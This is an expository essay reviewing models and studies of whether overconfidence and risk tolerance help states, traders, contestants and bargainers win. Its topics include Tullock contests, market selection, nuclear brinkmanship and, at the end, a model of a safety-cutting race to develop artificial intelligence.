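Suppose that γ is 2 and three neighbouring rulers have wealth of 20, 30 and 30. If the poorest attacks one of the others, he has a 31% chance of winning. He would then have 50 against the last ruler's 30 and a 74% chance of winning, so his chance of taking everything is 23%. If he waits while the other two fight each other, he will face a ruler with 60, and his chance drops to 10%. He should attack at once, although he will probably lose. He would prefer peace if he could count on it, because he would keep his 20, whereas a 23% chance of 80 is worth about 18 on average.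 But his richer neighbours gain on average from fighting, so he can't count on it.

This ruler would seem overconfident to an onlooker. An unbiased state in Johnson and colleagues' simulation would not attack at odds of 31%, because it doesn't consider how strong its neighbours may become. Overconfidence may therefore help in the simulation partly because it makes up for this lack of foresight, which a government could correct without deceiving itself.

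### From survivors to advice

The survivors in the simulation are mostly overconfident, but this doesn't mean a ruler would improve his chances by becoming overconfident. In a simple example, 100 bold states each fight up to five wars, and 100 cautious states each fight one. Every state starts with 10 units of land and always fights an opponent of its own size at even odds, and the winner absorbs the loser.

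| | 100 bold states | 100 cautious states |
|---|---|---|
| Wars each must win to survive | 5 | 1 |
| States that survive | about 3 | 50 |
| Land of each survivor | 320 | 20 |
| Average land per original state | 10 | 10 |

The three largest states are all bold, and each is 16 times the size of any cautious one. But boldness has added nothing to the average state's land, and it has cut the chance of survival from 50% to 3%, so 97 of the 100 bold states are gone. If the survivors then fought each other, one of the three largest would probably conquer the rest, and the last state left would be bold.

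The management scholar Jerker Denrell makes a similar point about companies. In a 2012 paper, he and Liu found that when success breeds further success, the highest performers are not the ones with the highest expected skill. Extreme success mostly reflects how strongly early gains compound, and they compound in the simulation too, because land brings resources and resources win wars. Johnson and colleagues' historical parallels, such as the scramble for Africa and the conquest of India, have the same weakness. They observe that successful conquerors typically made aggressive early moves, but knowing whether such moves helped would also require counting the aggressors who failed.

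But the case for boldness is stronger in the simulation than in my invented example, because caution offers so little safety there. A cautious state in the example could stop after one war, but in the simulation its stronger neighbours keep attacking it. When only one of 50 states is left at the end, the average state's line has a 2% chance of surviving. Even if the survivor always came from the overconfident half, an overconfident state's chance would be only 4%. A ruler in that world is almost certain to lose his state anyway, so he risks little by being bold, compared with a ruler whose neighbours would leave him in peace.

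How much a state loses in a defeat also matters. In the simulation, the loser of a war usually gives up one province, so a state with 18 can survive several defeats, though it can break apart at once if the lost province holds the capital. Where a single defeat is fatal, even good odds don't justify fighting again and again. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten even-money bets in a row, with a 60% chance of winning each, will on average end up with about six times his starting money, but he has a 99.4% chance of losing it all.

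Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe the Kelly rule as the betting rule with the highest expected growth of wealth. Under this rule, a gambler with a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet would stake 20% of his money each time. After six wins and four losses, he would be 22% richer. If he staked half his money each time, the same results would leave him 29% poorer. A similar effect may explain why extremely confident states did badly in the simulation.

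### What the simulation leaves out

In the main runs, war destroys nothing, and the winner takes a province from the loser. Johnson and colleagues also ran a version in which each side loses resources equal to a fixed share of what its opponent commits. If the share is 20%, a state with 100 units that attacks one with 150 loses 30 units, or 30% of what it has, while the stronger state loses 20 units, or 13%. These losses hurt overconfident states most, because the extra wars they start are always against stronger opponents.

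As the cost of war rose, the final median α fell, and overconfident states prevailed only while costs were fairly low. Johnson and colleagues expect that they would prevail at higher costs if the attack threshold were higher or if victory brought more than defeat took away. They also note that leaders often escape the costs of the wars they start. Still, they don't claim that overconfidence helps states today, and think it probably just makes it harder for governments to adjust to the rising cost of war. In Dziubiński and colleagues' model too, no ruler has a reason to attack when war destroys enough of what the winner would gain.

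States in the simulation also can't defend each other, although two states can attack the same victim without any agreement. Johnson and colleagues consider this difference informative because joint defence, unlike joint attack, requires coordination and some way to stop allies from leaving the fighting to others. They accept that defensive alliances would reduce the advantage of overconfidence. Leaving these alliances out of the simulation favoured attackers.

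Lars-Erik Cederman, one of the three researchers, had built simulations in which states could cooperate. In *Modeling the Democratic Peace as a Kantian Selection Process* (Cederman 2001), democracies surrounded by hostile states could achieve lasting peace, but only if they formed alliances as well as recognising each other. Sometimes they also needed collective security, in which states jointly resist aggression. *Conquest and Regime Change* also simulated states conquering each other, and it reproduced the way democracy has spread only when it included collective security. Neither simulation was about overconfidence, so they can't show how much of its advantage would remain if states could cooperate. But they show that cautious or cooperative states can hold out in a world of conquest if they can defend each other.

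The simulated states also cannot learn from their defeats. Johnson and colleagues argue that learning would only speed up the result, because states would copy the successful overconfident ones. This assumes that states would look at the winners and ignore the many overconfident states that had perished. If a state lowered its estimate of its own strength after losing a war it had expected to win, overconfidence might well fade, as it did in Li and colleagues' simulation when bluffers lost their reputation after being exposed in a fight.

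The simulated states also can't bargain, so they never reach the settlements that Fearon described. A catalogue of such models lists no available code for the one by Johnson and colleagues, so other researchers would have to rebuild the program to test any of these changes.

### Which beliefs survive in markets

Economists have asked the same question about traders in financial markets, where accurate beliefs often do last. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that fail to make profits, and others later extended the idea to investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when markets favor accurate beliefs. In complete markets, a trader's survival depends only on how accurate his beliefs are and how patient he is.

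Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, explain the mechanism with an example in which one of two things happens each day. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and traders can buy claims that pay out if it rains or if it stays dry. For each trader, the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so he is more averse to risk than the leader in the territorial dispute, for whom value grew with the square root. His best plan is to divide his investment in proportion to the probabilities he believes. An accurate trader puts 40% on rain and 60% on dry weather, and a trader who has the odds reversed does the opposite.

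Both traders pay the same prices, so the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by half on a rainy day and falls by a third on a dry day. If the two start out equally rich and 40 of the next 100 days are rainy, the mistaken trader will end up with about 1/3,300 of the accurate trader's wealth. The price of a claim on rain is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it begins at 0.5 and moves towards the true chance of 0.4 as the accurate trader comes to own nearly everything.

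Patience can make up for a false belief. In this example, if the accurate trader reinvests 90% of his wealth each day, the mistaken one will outlast him by reinvesting more than about 97.6%. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these markets, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which markets select for correct beliefs. Blume and Easley, in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), note that this selection can fail when markets are incomplete, when total consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. Kogan, Ross and colleagues, in *Market Selection* (2009), show that the market selection hypothesis holds if resources or relative risk aversion are bounded, but can't be extended much further. Massari, in *Market selection in large economies* (2019), found that attitudes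 to risk do matter when there are very many tiny traders. Traders who expect high returns save more if they are not too risk-averse, and the market can then select against correct beliefs, though prices still end up reflecting accurate ones.

When markets are incomplete, optimists can bid up an asset's price so far that accurate traders prefer to spend their money now rather than invest it. This is the right choice for them, but their wealth shrinks until they no longer affect the market. So whether traders survive in a market doesn't show whether they chose well.

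Accurate traders have two advantages that unbiased states lack in the simulated wars. They make the best decision their beliefs allow, while the states follow a fixed threshold whether or not it suits them. They can also profit from a mistaken trader by betting as much as they like against him, while an unbiased state has to wait for an overconfident neighbour to attack it. Without the second advantage, accurate traders can lose to overconfident ones. Blume and Easley discuss a model by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues in which overconfident traders come to dominate, but the model takes prices from outside, so the traders aren't really trading with each other. States are worse off than either kind of trader, since nobody can sell a government reliable insurance against being conquered.

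## Does believing you will win help you win?

Johnson and Fowler's model and the simulated wars both leave out the most familiar argument for confidence, that hope makes people try harder, as in Wrangham's performance hypothesis. Economists have studied this argument with models in which rivals choose how hard to try. In these models, believing he will win can raise or lower a player's effort, depending on what he is wrong about and how many rivals he has.

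### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model in 1980. Each player's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so a player who puts in 30 units of effort against a rival's 20 wins 60% of the time. Neither player gets his effort back, whether he wins or loses. Economists use the model for patent races, election campaigns, lawsuits and wars. It is the formula Dziubiński and colleagues used for conquest, with γ set to 1.

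Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. Two equally able players who judge their chances accurately will each spend 25. Each wins half the time and gains 25 on average after subtracting his effort. Neither wants to spend a 26th unit, because it would cost 1 and raise his chance of winning by slightly less than one percentage point, which is worth slightly less than 1.

### Why a sure winner tries less

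Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, consider a player who overrates the effect of his effort by a factor λ. If he spends a and his rival spends b, he believes that his chance of winning is

λa / (λa + b)

when it is really a / (a + b). He is right about the value of the prize and the cost of effort. His rival knows that he is wrong about himself, and he knows that she disagrees with him, but each trusts his or her own judgement.

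Suppose λ is 2 and the rival is accurate. If both spent 25, the overconfident player would put his chance of winning at 67%. He would think his 25th unit had added only about 0.9 percentage points to that chance, which isn't worth the unit, so he spends less. His rival expects this and spends slightly less too. The table shows the outcome for several values of λ.

| λ | His believed chance | His true chance | His effort | Her effort | His average gain | Her average gain |
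|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 50% | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 65% | 48% | 23 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| 4 | 75% | 43% | 19 | 25 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 85% | 36% | 13 | 23 | 23 | 41 |

The overconfident player's average gain barely falls, because he saves about as much on effort as he loses in prizes. His mistake mainly benefits his rival. Santos-Pinto (2021) proves in *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?* that an overconfident player in a two-player contest is always less likely to win than an equally able rival with accurate beliefs, and that the rival always gains from the error.

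Underconfidence also lowers effort, because a player who thinks his effort has little effect sees little point in trying. If two equally able players are both overconfident, the more overconfident one tries less and usually loses. An overconfident player tries harder than an underconfident one only if his error is smaller, measured as a ratio. So when two players are equally able, the one who judges himself more accurately is more likely to win.

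Confidence has a different effect on a player who thinks he is behind. Suppose a player's effort counts for only half as much as his rival's. If he knows this, he spends 22 and wins a third of the time. If he believes he is her equal, he spends 25 and wins 35% of the time, but his average gain falls from 11 to 10. Overconfidence is more dangerous for the favourite. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that enough of it can turn any advantage into a disadvantage. A player who is twice as effective as his rival normally wins two times in three, but he will win less than half the time if he overrates his effectiveness by a factor of about six.

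### When luck decides a close race

Economists also use the tournament model, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen devised in 1981 to study promotions. Each player's output depends on his effort and on luck, and the player with the higher output wins. An overconfident player overestimates how much output each unit of effort produces.

An overconfident contestant thinks each hour of his work is more productive than it is, which encourages him to work. But he also thinks he is further ahead than he is, so an extra hour seems less necessary. If he is only slightly overconfident, he still expects a close race, so the encouragement is stronger. If he is very overconfident, he thinks he can win comfortably with little work. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) therefore find, in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, that effort relative to the rival's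 first rises with confidence and then falls.

In one example, the prize is worth 1, effort costs half its square, and the difference between the two players' luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Against an accurate rival of equal ability, a player with a λ of 2 wins about 58% of the time. With a λ of 4 he wins 53% of the time, and with a λ of 6 he wins 49%. Even at his most successful he comes out behind on average, because the extra effort costs him more than the extra victories are worth. (Santos-Pinto finds that slight overconfidence can leave a player better off in some tournaments, but strong overconfidence never does.)

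Slight overconfidence helps a player win this kind of tournament but not a Tullock contest, because the two turn effort into output differently. A Tullock contest is equivalent to a tournament in which output is luck plus the logarithm of effort. A player who overrates his effort by a factor λ therefore expects a fixed amount of extra output, however hard he tries. This perceived head start gives him a reason to try harder only if he would otherwise think he was behind.

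Santos-Pinto also describes tournaments in which even slight overconfidence lowers effort, because the player thinks his talent can replace work, like a student who believes he is clever enough not to revise. Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted*, assumes instead that workers think talent makes their effort more productive. A little overconfidence then improves a worker's chance of promotion and too much reduces it, while an underconfident worker always has a smaller chance than an unbiased rival.

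### More than two rivals

In the 2025 version of *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris look at contests with more than two players. Someone who faces many rivals expects to lose more often than not, even if he overrates himself, so overconfidence is less likely to make him complacent. When overconfident and accurate players of equal ability compete, the overconfident ones try harder as long as λ is below (n − 1)², where n is the number of players. The limit is 16 for five players. For two players it is 1, which fits the finding that any overconfidence is a handicap there.

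Suppose five equally able firms compete for a patent worth 100. The table shows one firm's average gain, depending on whether it estimates the effect of its spending correctly or at twice its true value.

| | Other four accurate | Other four overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate firm | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Overconfident firm | 5.3 | −2.2 |

If all five firms are accurate, each spends 16 and wins a fifth of the time. If one becomes overconfident, it spends 25 and its rivals cut back to about 14 each, so it wins 30% of the time and its average profit rises despite the extra spending. But if the other four are already overconfident, a fifth overconfident firm loses money, while an accurate one spends almost nothing and roughly breaks even. In Johnson and Fowler's model, however, an individual could gain by being overconfident even when everyone else was.

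When all five firms are overconfident, they spend 111 between them on a prize worth 100. In a Tullock contest, accurate players never spend more in total than the prize is worth. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that overconfidence also attracts more players into a contest and can keep accurate ones out. If five firms overrate themselves threefold, an accurate sixth firm does best to stay out, because the five spend 122 between them.

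These results assume that the overconfident players are as able as the others. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also consider less able players who face two or more abler rivals with accurate beliefs, and who wrongly think they are as able as those rivals. Their overconfidence makes them try harder than they otherwise would, but they always try less hard than their rivals and are less likely to win.

### Thinking that effort is cheap

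Overconfidence has a different effect if the player underestimates how burdensome effort is. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, modelled such a player against a rival who judges this accurately. Because effort seems less burdensome to him, he always wants to exert more, however likely he thinks he is to win.

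If one player in the two-player contest for a prize of 100 thinks effort costs half what it does, he spends 44 and his rival spends 22, so he wins two times in three. But on average he gains 22 and his rival gains 11, whereas each would gain 25 if both judged the cost correctly.

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that moderate overconfidence can improve a player's performance relative to an unbiased opponent and can even bring him an advantage "in absolute terms". The example supports this if the phrase refers to his chance of winning, which rises from 50% to 67%, but contradicts it if the phrase refers to what he gains after costs. In *On the Positive Effects of Overconfident Self-Perception in Teams* (2011), the same three economists use the stricter standard, comparing what an overconfident person receives, given his true ability, with what he would receive if everyone were accurate.

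An overconfident player can make an absolute gain of this stricter kind in a contest if he really is stronger. Suppose effort costs his rival 50% more than it costs him. If he is accurate, he wins 60% of the time and gains 36 on average. If he thinks his effort costs half what it really does, he wins 75% of the time and gains 37.5, because he puts in more effort and she cuts hers from 16 to 12.5. If their costs are swapped, the same mistake raises his chance of winning from 40% to 57% but halves his average gain from 16 to 8.

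In all these cases, a false belief can raise a player's average gain only by changing what other people do. If they don't react, no level of effort gives him a higher average gain than the one he would choose with accurate beliefs. Ludwig and colleagues find the same in teams where one person's hard work makes his partner's work more productive. An overconfident person works harder than is best for him, but he may still benefit if his partner knows this and works harder in response. If his partner doesn't know, he ends up worse off.

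Santos-Pinto and Sekeris defend their own version by arguing that overconfident people seldom underestimate how burdensome effort is. They say that political leaders and managers usually understand the stakes and the effort required but overrate their chances. This seems too generous to political leaders, who have often expected wars to be short and easy. A leader can also make both mistakes at once, and then the model can't predict whether he will try too hard or not hard enough unless we know the size of each mistake.

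### Does confidence make people try harder?

More confident athletes tend to perform better, which seems to support the familiar view that confidence helps. Woodman and Hardy (2003), in *The relative impact of cognitive anxiety and self-confidence upon sport performance*, pooled 48 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between self-confidence and performance. This is a modest link, with differences in confidence associated with about 6% of the variation in performance, though even a small edge may matter between well-matched opponents. But these studies mostly compare different athletes, and the more confident ones may be more skilled.

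The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues looked instead at what happens when the same person becomes more confident. In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2002), they had students play a logic game repeatedly and measured their self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a particular task well. In one experiment they raised the self-efficacy of 43 of the 87 players, and those 43 then did worse in the next game. In the other, players with higher self-efficacy became too sure that they had read the clues correctly and made more logical errors.

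Vancouver and Kendall (2006) found a similar pattern among students taking a series of exams. Students with higher self-efficacy (confidence in their ability) got better marks than other students. But when a student felt more confident than usual before an exam, he planned to study less and did worse.

Later work by Vancouver and colleagues fits the non-monotonic effect in the contest models. People with very low self-efficacy put no effort into a task because they thought it hopeless. Once they thought success possible, they put in a lot of effort, but less as their confidence rose further. The psychologists Albert Bandura, who developed the idea of self-efficacy, and Edwin Locke rejected the conclusion that confidence harms performance. In a 2003 paper, they pointed to the many studies, including experiments, in which higher self-efficacy led to more effort and better results. The two sides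 may partly be describing different tasks, since confidence should help most when people would otherwise give up and hurt most when they would otherwise prepare carefully.

A logic game or an exam has no opponent who reacts, so these studies don't test the contest models directly. Laboratory Tullock contests do have opponents, and players often spend far more than the theory predicts. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that overconfidence about the effect of one's effort can't explain this in two-player contests, where it lowers spending, but might explain it in larger ones. They suggest an experiment that varies both the players' confidence and the number of players.

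### Why confident people tend to win anyway

Suppose strong players beat weak ones 80% of the time, and everyone overestimates their chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Strong players then expect to win 90% of the time and weak players 30%, so the more confident players win far more often. But if everyone judged their chances correctly, the strong would still win 80% of the time, assuming overconfidence hadn't affected how hard anyone tried. Confidence predicts victory in this example only because it reflects ability.

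Researchers sometimes try to avoid this problem by subtracting people's real ability from their self-rating and checking whether the difference predicts success, but this doesn't solve it. Suppose that three people have tested abilities of 5, 5 and 8 out of 10 and rate themselves 5, 8 and 8, and that only the self-rating affects how happy they are. The second person overrates himself and is happier than the first, so overrating seems to have helped. But the third person, who rates himself accurately, is just as happy as the second.

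Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, used a method that separates these possibilities. They drew on five studies of 2,823 people in total, which let them compare people's reasoning or vocabulary ability with their own view of it. They tested six hypotheses against each other, including that accuracy is best, that overrating oneself is best, and that slightly overrating oneself is best. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how highly people rated themselves, whatever their ability. They found only scattered effects of overrating itself, and little support for the hypothesis that slightly overrating oneself is best. However, they measured wellbeing and relationships, not whether people beat a rival, and real ability matters much more to winning than to being content.

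Success also causes confidence. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) pooled studies that followed the same people over time and found that past performance predicted later self-efficacy better than self-efficacy predicted later performance. Both effects can occur together, as in a model by the economist Daniel Krähmer (2007), described by Santos-Pinto, in which players learn about their relative ability from a series of contests. A player who overrates himself tends to try hard, win more often, and become more confident still. A player who underrates himself becomes discouraged. After enough rounds, an observer might conclude from the confident player's wins that he was more able, even if the two started out equal.

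Looking only at winners misleads in the opposite way. *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2023) presents a model of promotion in which overconfident workers try harder, win promotion more often and see their wages grow faster. But among promoted workers, those who are not overconfident have higher expected ability, because they put in less effort and so had to be better to win. A company whose managers are mostly overconfident could credit their confidence with their success and still have promoted the less able candidates.

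## Does caring less about risk help a rival win?

A rival who judges his chances correctly can still be bold if he minds risk less than others do. When all the rivals have accurate beliefs, he usually gets the better deal in bargaining. His advantage is less reliable in contests, crises and races, where the more cautious rival sometimes does better.

### Bargaining under the threat of a fight

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has other wealth of 10, a war would cost each of them 10, and each would win half the time. A risk-neutral state values the war at 40 (half of 100, less 10), so it refuses any share below 40. Now take a risk-averse state whose utility is the square root of its wealth. It would have 100 after a victory and nothing after a defeat, so its average utility from war is 5 (the average of 10 and 0), the same as from a certain wealth of 25. It already has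 10, so it would accept a share as low as 15 rather than fight.

If a rival knows this and can make a final offer, it will offer 15 and keep 85. The risk-averse state does badly even when neither side can dictate terms. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each side's gain is how much better off it is with a deal than without one, measured on its own scale of value. Two risk-neutral states would then divide the territory equally, but a risk-averse state facing an equally strong risk-neutral one would get only 36.

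If both states are risk-averse, they again divide the territory equally, so neither gains land if both become bolder. But they lose some protection against war, because two risk-averse states prefer any split between 15–85 and 85–15 to fighting, while two risk-neutral states prefer only those between 40–60 and 60–40. If each state wrongly believed it had a 65% chance of victory, the risk-neutral states would each demand at least 55 and so would fight, while the risk-averse states would each still settle for 32.

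In these examples, war is a gamble and the settlement is certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that are themselves risky. They found that Nash's solution then no longer always penalises caution, because others must offer a more risk-averse player better terms to compensate him for the risk of agreeing.

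Suppose two states with 25 each could drill for oil together by putting in 16 each. Half the time they would find nothing, and half the time they would have 100 to divide. A risk-neutral state will take part if its share of the 100 is at least 32, but a risk-averse one needs at least 40. Nash's bargaining solution gives the risk-averse state 54 and its risk-neutral partner 46. A peace treaty that requires disarmament is a similar gamble, because the other side may break it. A cautious government could therefore get better terms than a bold one if peace seemed riskier than carrying on as before.

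The way the two sides negotiate also matters. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* considers two people who make incompatible demands and then wait for each other to give in, while the time left to enjoy the prize runs out. More risk-averse people give in earlier. But when the two bargainers come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, a person does worse if the other group becomes more risk-averse. In equilibrium, each group has to keep the other willing to wait, and risk-averse people will wait only if they expect a quick concession, so their opponents concede faster.

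How much caution hurts a bargainer also depends on the theory of how people treat risk. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) uses a theory in which people weigh probabilities unevenly instead of valuing each extra unit of money less. In this model, attitudes to risk affect the bargain only if the players like risk, and a player who becomes more risk-averse gets a larger share.

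### Effort as a stake and as protection

When rivals compete through effort, a cautious player may want to put in less because he usually can't recover that effort if he loses. But he may also want to put in more because effort makes losing less likely.

In a Tullock contest for a prize of 100, two risk-neutral players spend 25 each. If each starts with 50 and one is risk-averse, the risk-averse player spends 21 against his rival's 25 and wins 46% of the time. His average gain falls only slightly, because he spends less, but his rival's rises from 25 to 29.

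The result changes if the loser ends up with nothing however much he spent, because effort then reduces a player's payoff only if he wins. Suppose the winner must deduct his spending from the same prize. Two risk-neutral players would spend 33 each. A risk-averse player would spend 47 against a risk-neutral rival's 36 and win 56% of the time, because he is more willing than his rival to give up part of the prize for a better chance of winning.

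Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, prove that the more risk-averse player is always more likely to win when liability is limited in this way. Without limited liability, they found no single answer. If the players share the prize in proportion to their effort, they face no risk, so their attitudes to risk make no difference. Meyer, Saving and colleagues (2018), in *Risk and risk aversion effects in contests with contingent payments*, also found that the effect of risk aversion reverses when only winners pay.

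Risk aversion lowers effort in the usual kind of contest between equal players if the players are also prudent, meaning that they save more when their future income becomes less certain. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt found this for two players, and Nicolas Treich later extended it to more. Kai Konrad and Harris Schlesinger showed in 1997 that, in general, risk aversion can either raise or lower effort. Ireland (2004) found that risk aversion reduces total effort in a contest where the prize goes to whoever spends most, but that the more risk-averse players may spend more than the others.

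Risk-averse people tend to spend less in laboratory Tullock contests than risk-neutral or risk-seeking people do, according to five experiments cited in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013). They presumably won less often as a result, but they didn't necessarily earn less. In 28 of the 30 experiments that the paper reviews, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium for risk-neutral players. The median excess was 72%, and in some experiments the average player lost money.

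In a two-player contest for a prize of 100, if both players overspend by 72%, each spends 43 and gains only 7 on average. A cautious player who spent 20 against such a rival would win only 32% of the time but gain about 12 on average, more than he would by matching the rival's spending.

Tolerance for risk probably doesn't explain the overspending, since most people in experiments are risk-averse. Some people seem to like winning for its own sake. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, and those who paid more for it also tended to spend more when the prize was real. An observer could easily mistake this desire to win for indifference to risk.

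### Gambling when behind

So far the players have chosen how much to spend, but a rival can also choose how risky a method to use, such as a surprise attack instead of a steady advance. Suppose that one side performs one point better than the other on average, and that luck adds a random amount to the difference, following a bell curve. The table shows each side's chance of winning as the spread of the luck (its standard deviation) grows.

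| Spread of outcomes | Side one point behind | Side one point ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |

The weaker side almost doubles its chance of winning by choosing a method that doubles the spread. With a spread of 2, it could fall up to a full point further behind on average before its chance dropped back to 16%. For the stronger side, choosing the riskier method lowers the chance of winning.

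A side that cares only about winning will gamble when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead, even if it has no taste for risk. A side that is always reckless will do worse when it is the favourite, and one that is always cautious will do worse when it is the underdog. But an underdog may have good reason to play safe if the size of the defeat matters, because doubling the spread from 1 to 2 raises its chance of losing by more than three points from 2% to 16%.

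The stronger side can't always avoid gambling. In *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest*, Rtischev models a contest in which only relative performance counts, and players who begin with unequal wealth can place bets that lose money on average. The poorer players bet because they would otherwise lose, and the richer ones then bet to defend their lead. In the equilibrium Rtischev considers most robust, the poorer players make the larger bets.

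### When only the top result counts

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that whether winner-take-all contests favour people who like risk depends on the number of competitors. Economists had long supposed that such contests do. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, each player inherits a preference for a particular gamble, and the player with the highest result in each group leaves all the offspring.

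Taking more risk does not in itself help a player beat a rival. For example, suppose players meet in pairs, the higher payoff wins, and each player has one of three gambles that pay 1 on average. The safe gamble always pays 1. The moderate one pays 1.5 two times in three and otherwise nothing. The long shot pays 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25. The moderate gamble beats the safe one two times in three, the safe one beats the long shot two times in three, and the long shot beats the moderate one five times in nine, so no gamble has the edge over both of the others.

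The long shot does better in larger groups. One long-shot player among nine safe ones wins a third of the time, while an equal share would be a tenth. Long-shot players win more than their share against safe players in any group of five or more, however many of each there are. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, selection favours the gamble with the best chance of the very highest results. But if the whole population competes in a single contest, a gamble is sure to take over only if it can produce results that the others cannot.

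A state usually has few rivals, so the model's small-group case probably fits wars better than its large-group case. The model also rewards only first place and lets players gamble afresh in each generation, whereas a state that repeatedly gambles with its survival will probably be ruined eventually. Dekel and Scotchmer also describe a contest model by Karl Wärneryd in which players with many different attitudes to risk can survive together, because competition uses up most of what the winners gain. In the unusual cases where only one type survives, it is the one closest to risk neutrality.

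Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that contests over mates might explain why men take more risks than women. They cite, for example, a sample of male elephant seals in which fewer than one in ten ever bred, but they call their evidence for the link to humans "at best indirect". In one of the contest experiments that Sheremeta reviews, women spent 25% more than men, so even if men like risk more, they don't always compete harder.

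### Brinkmanship

Two states with nuclear weapons cannot settle a dispute by fighting, since both would be destroyed. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they compete instead by running risks. Neither state can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, but either can prolong a crisis that might get out of control. The crisis grows more dangerous until one of them backs down or nuclear war breaks out.

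The political scientist Robert Powell turned this into a formal model. In his account, a state's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it would accept in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth w, backing down costs s and disaster costs d, this limit is

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

A state with a w of 10, an s of 10 and a d of 190 would accept a risk of up to 10%. A state is more resolute if it cares more about the dispute or fears disaster less.

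The more resolute state need not prevail in a nuclear crisis, although several earlier analyses concluded that it should. Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that crises happen only when the balance of resolve is unclear. If each state knew which was more resolute, the more resolute one would prevail, but without a crisis, because the other would give way at once instead of running a risk for nothing.

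Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which both sides pay the loser's bid, because both run the risk until one gives in. Each state must decide how much risk to bid without knowing the other's resolve, which is the most risk it would run. A state bids more if it is more resolute or if its opponent thinks it is resolute, and less if it thinks its opponent is resolute. A very resolute state that overrates its opponent's resolve may therefore give in to a less resolute one. States also stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%. A state whose resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

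Using an earlier version of the model, Powell (1988) finds in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and can lower its average payoff. He also finds that correcting misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

A much simpler game, in which the states know each other's payoffs, shows how resolve can backfire. Each state chooses once, at the same moment, whether to stand firm or yield. If only one stands firm, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both stand firm, each loses 100. If both yield, neither gains or loses. In one equilibrium, each state stands firm 10% of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between standing firm and yielding. Each therefore prevails 9% of the time.

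Suppose the first state now values prevailing at 30. Its resolve, by Powell's measure, rises from 18% to 31%. To keep it indifferent, the second state now has to stand firm 25% of the time. The first state still stands firm 10% of the time, because the second state's payoffs haven't changed. The first state therefore prevails only 7.5% of the time, and the second 22.5%. The first state's average payoff falls from −1 to −2.5, and the risk that both stand firm rises from 1% to 2.5%.

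This equilibrium requires the second state to stand firm more often when its rival becomes more eager, but a real government might well stand firm less often. The game also has equilibria in which one state always stands firm and the other always yields, and a state with a fiercer reputation may find it easier to reach the one in which its rival yields. In Powell's 2003 version, a more resolute state presses harder and does better if its opponent believes it is resolute, but its resolve also makes the crisis more dangerous for both states.

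Powell applied the model to a proposed American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. By reducing the expected damage from an attack, the system would make the United States more willing to run risks. An opponent would then be somewhat more likely to back down, but unless the system were extremely effective, the risk of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States would rise. Powell stresses that American leaders would press harder even if they understood the system's flaws perfectly, because they would expect less damage from an attack than before.

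Crises may also depend on military strength, which plays almost no part in the standard model. In Powell's (2015) *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, a challenger chooses how much force to use, and using more force creates more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

### Races in which everyone bears the risk

In a nuclear crisis, either side can end the danger by giving in. A competitor in a race to develop a dangerous technology may not be able to, because a rival's project could still go wrong and hurt everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to develop artificial intelligence, but the model can also describe other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

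Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

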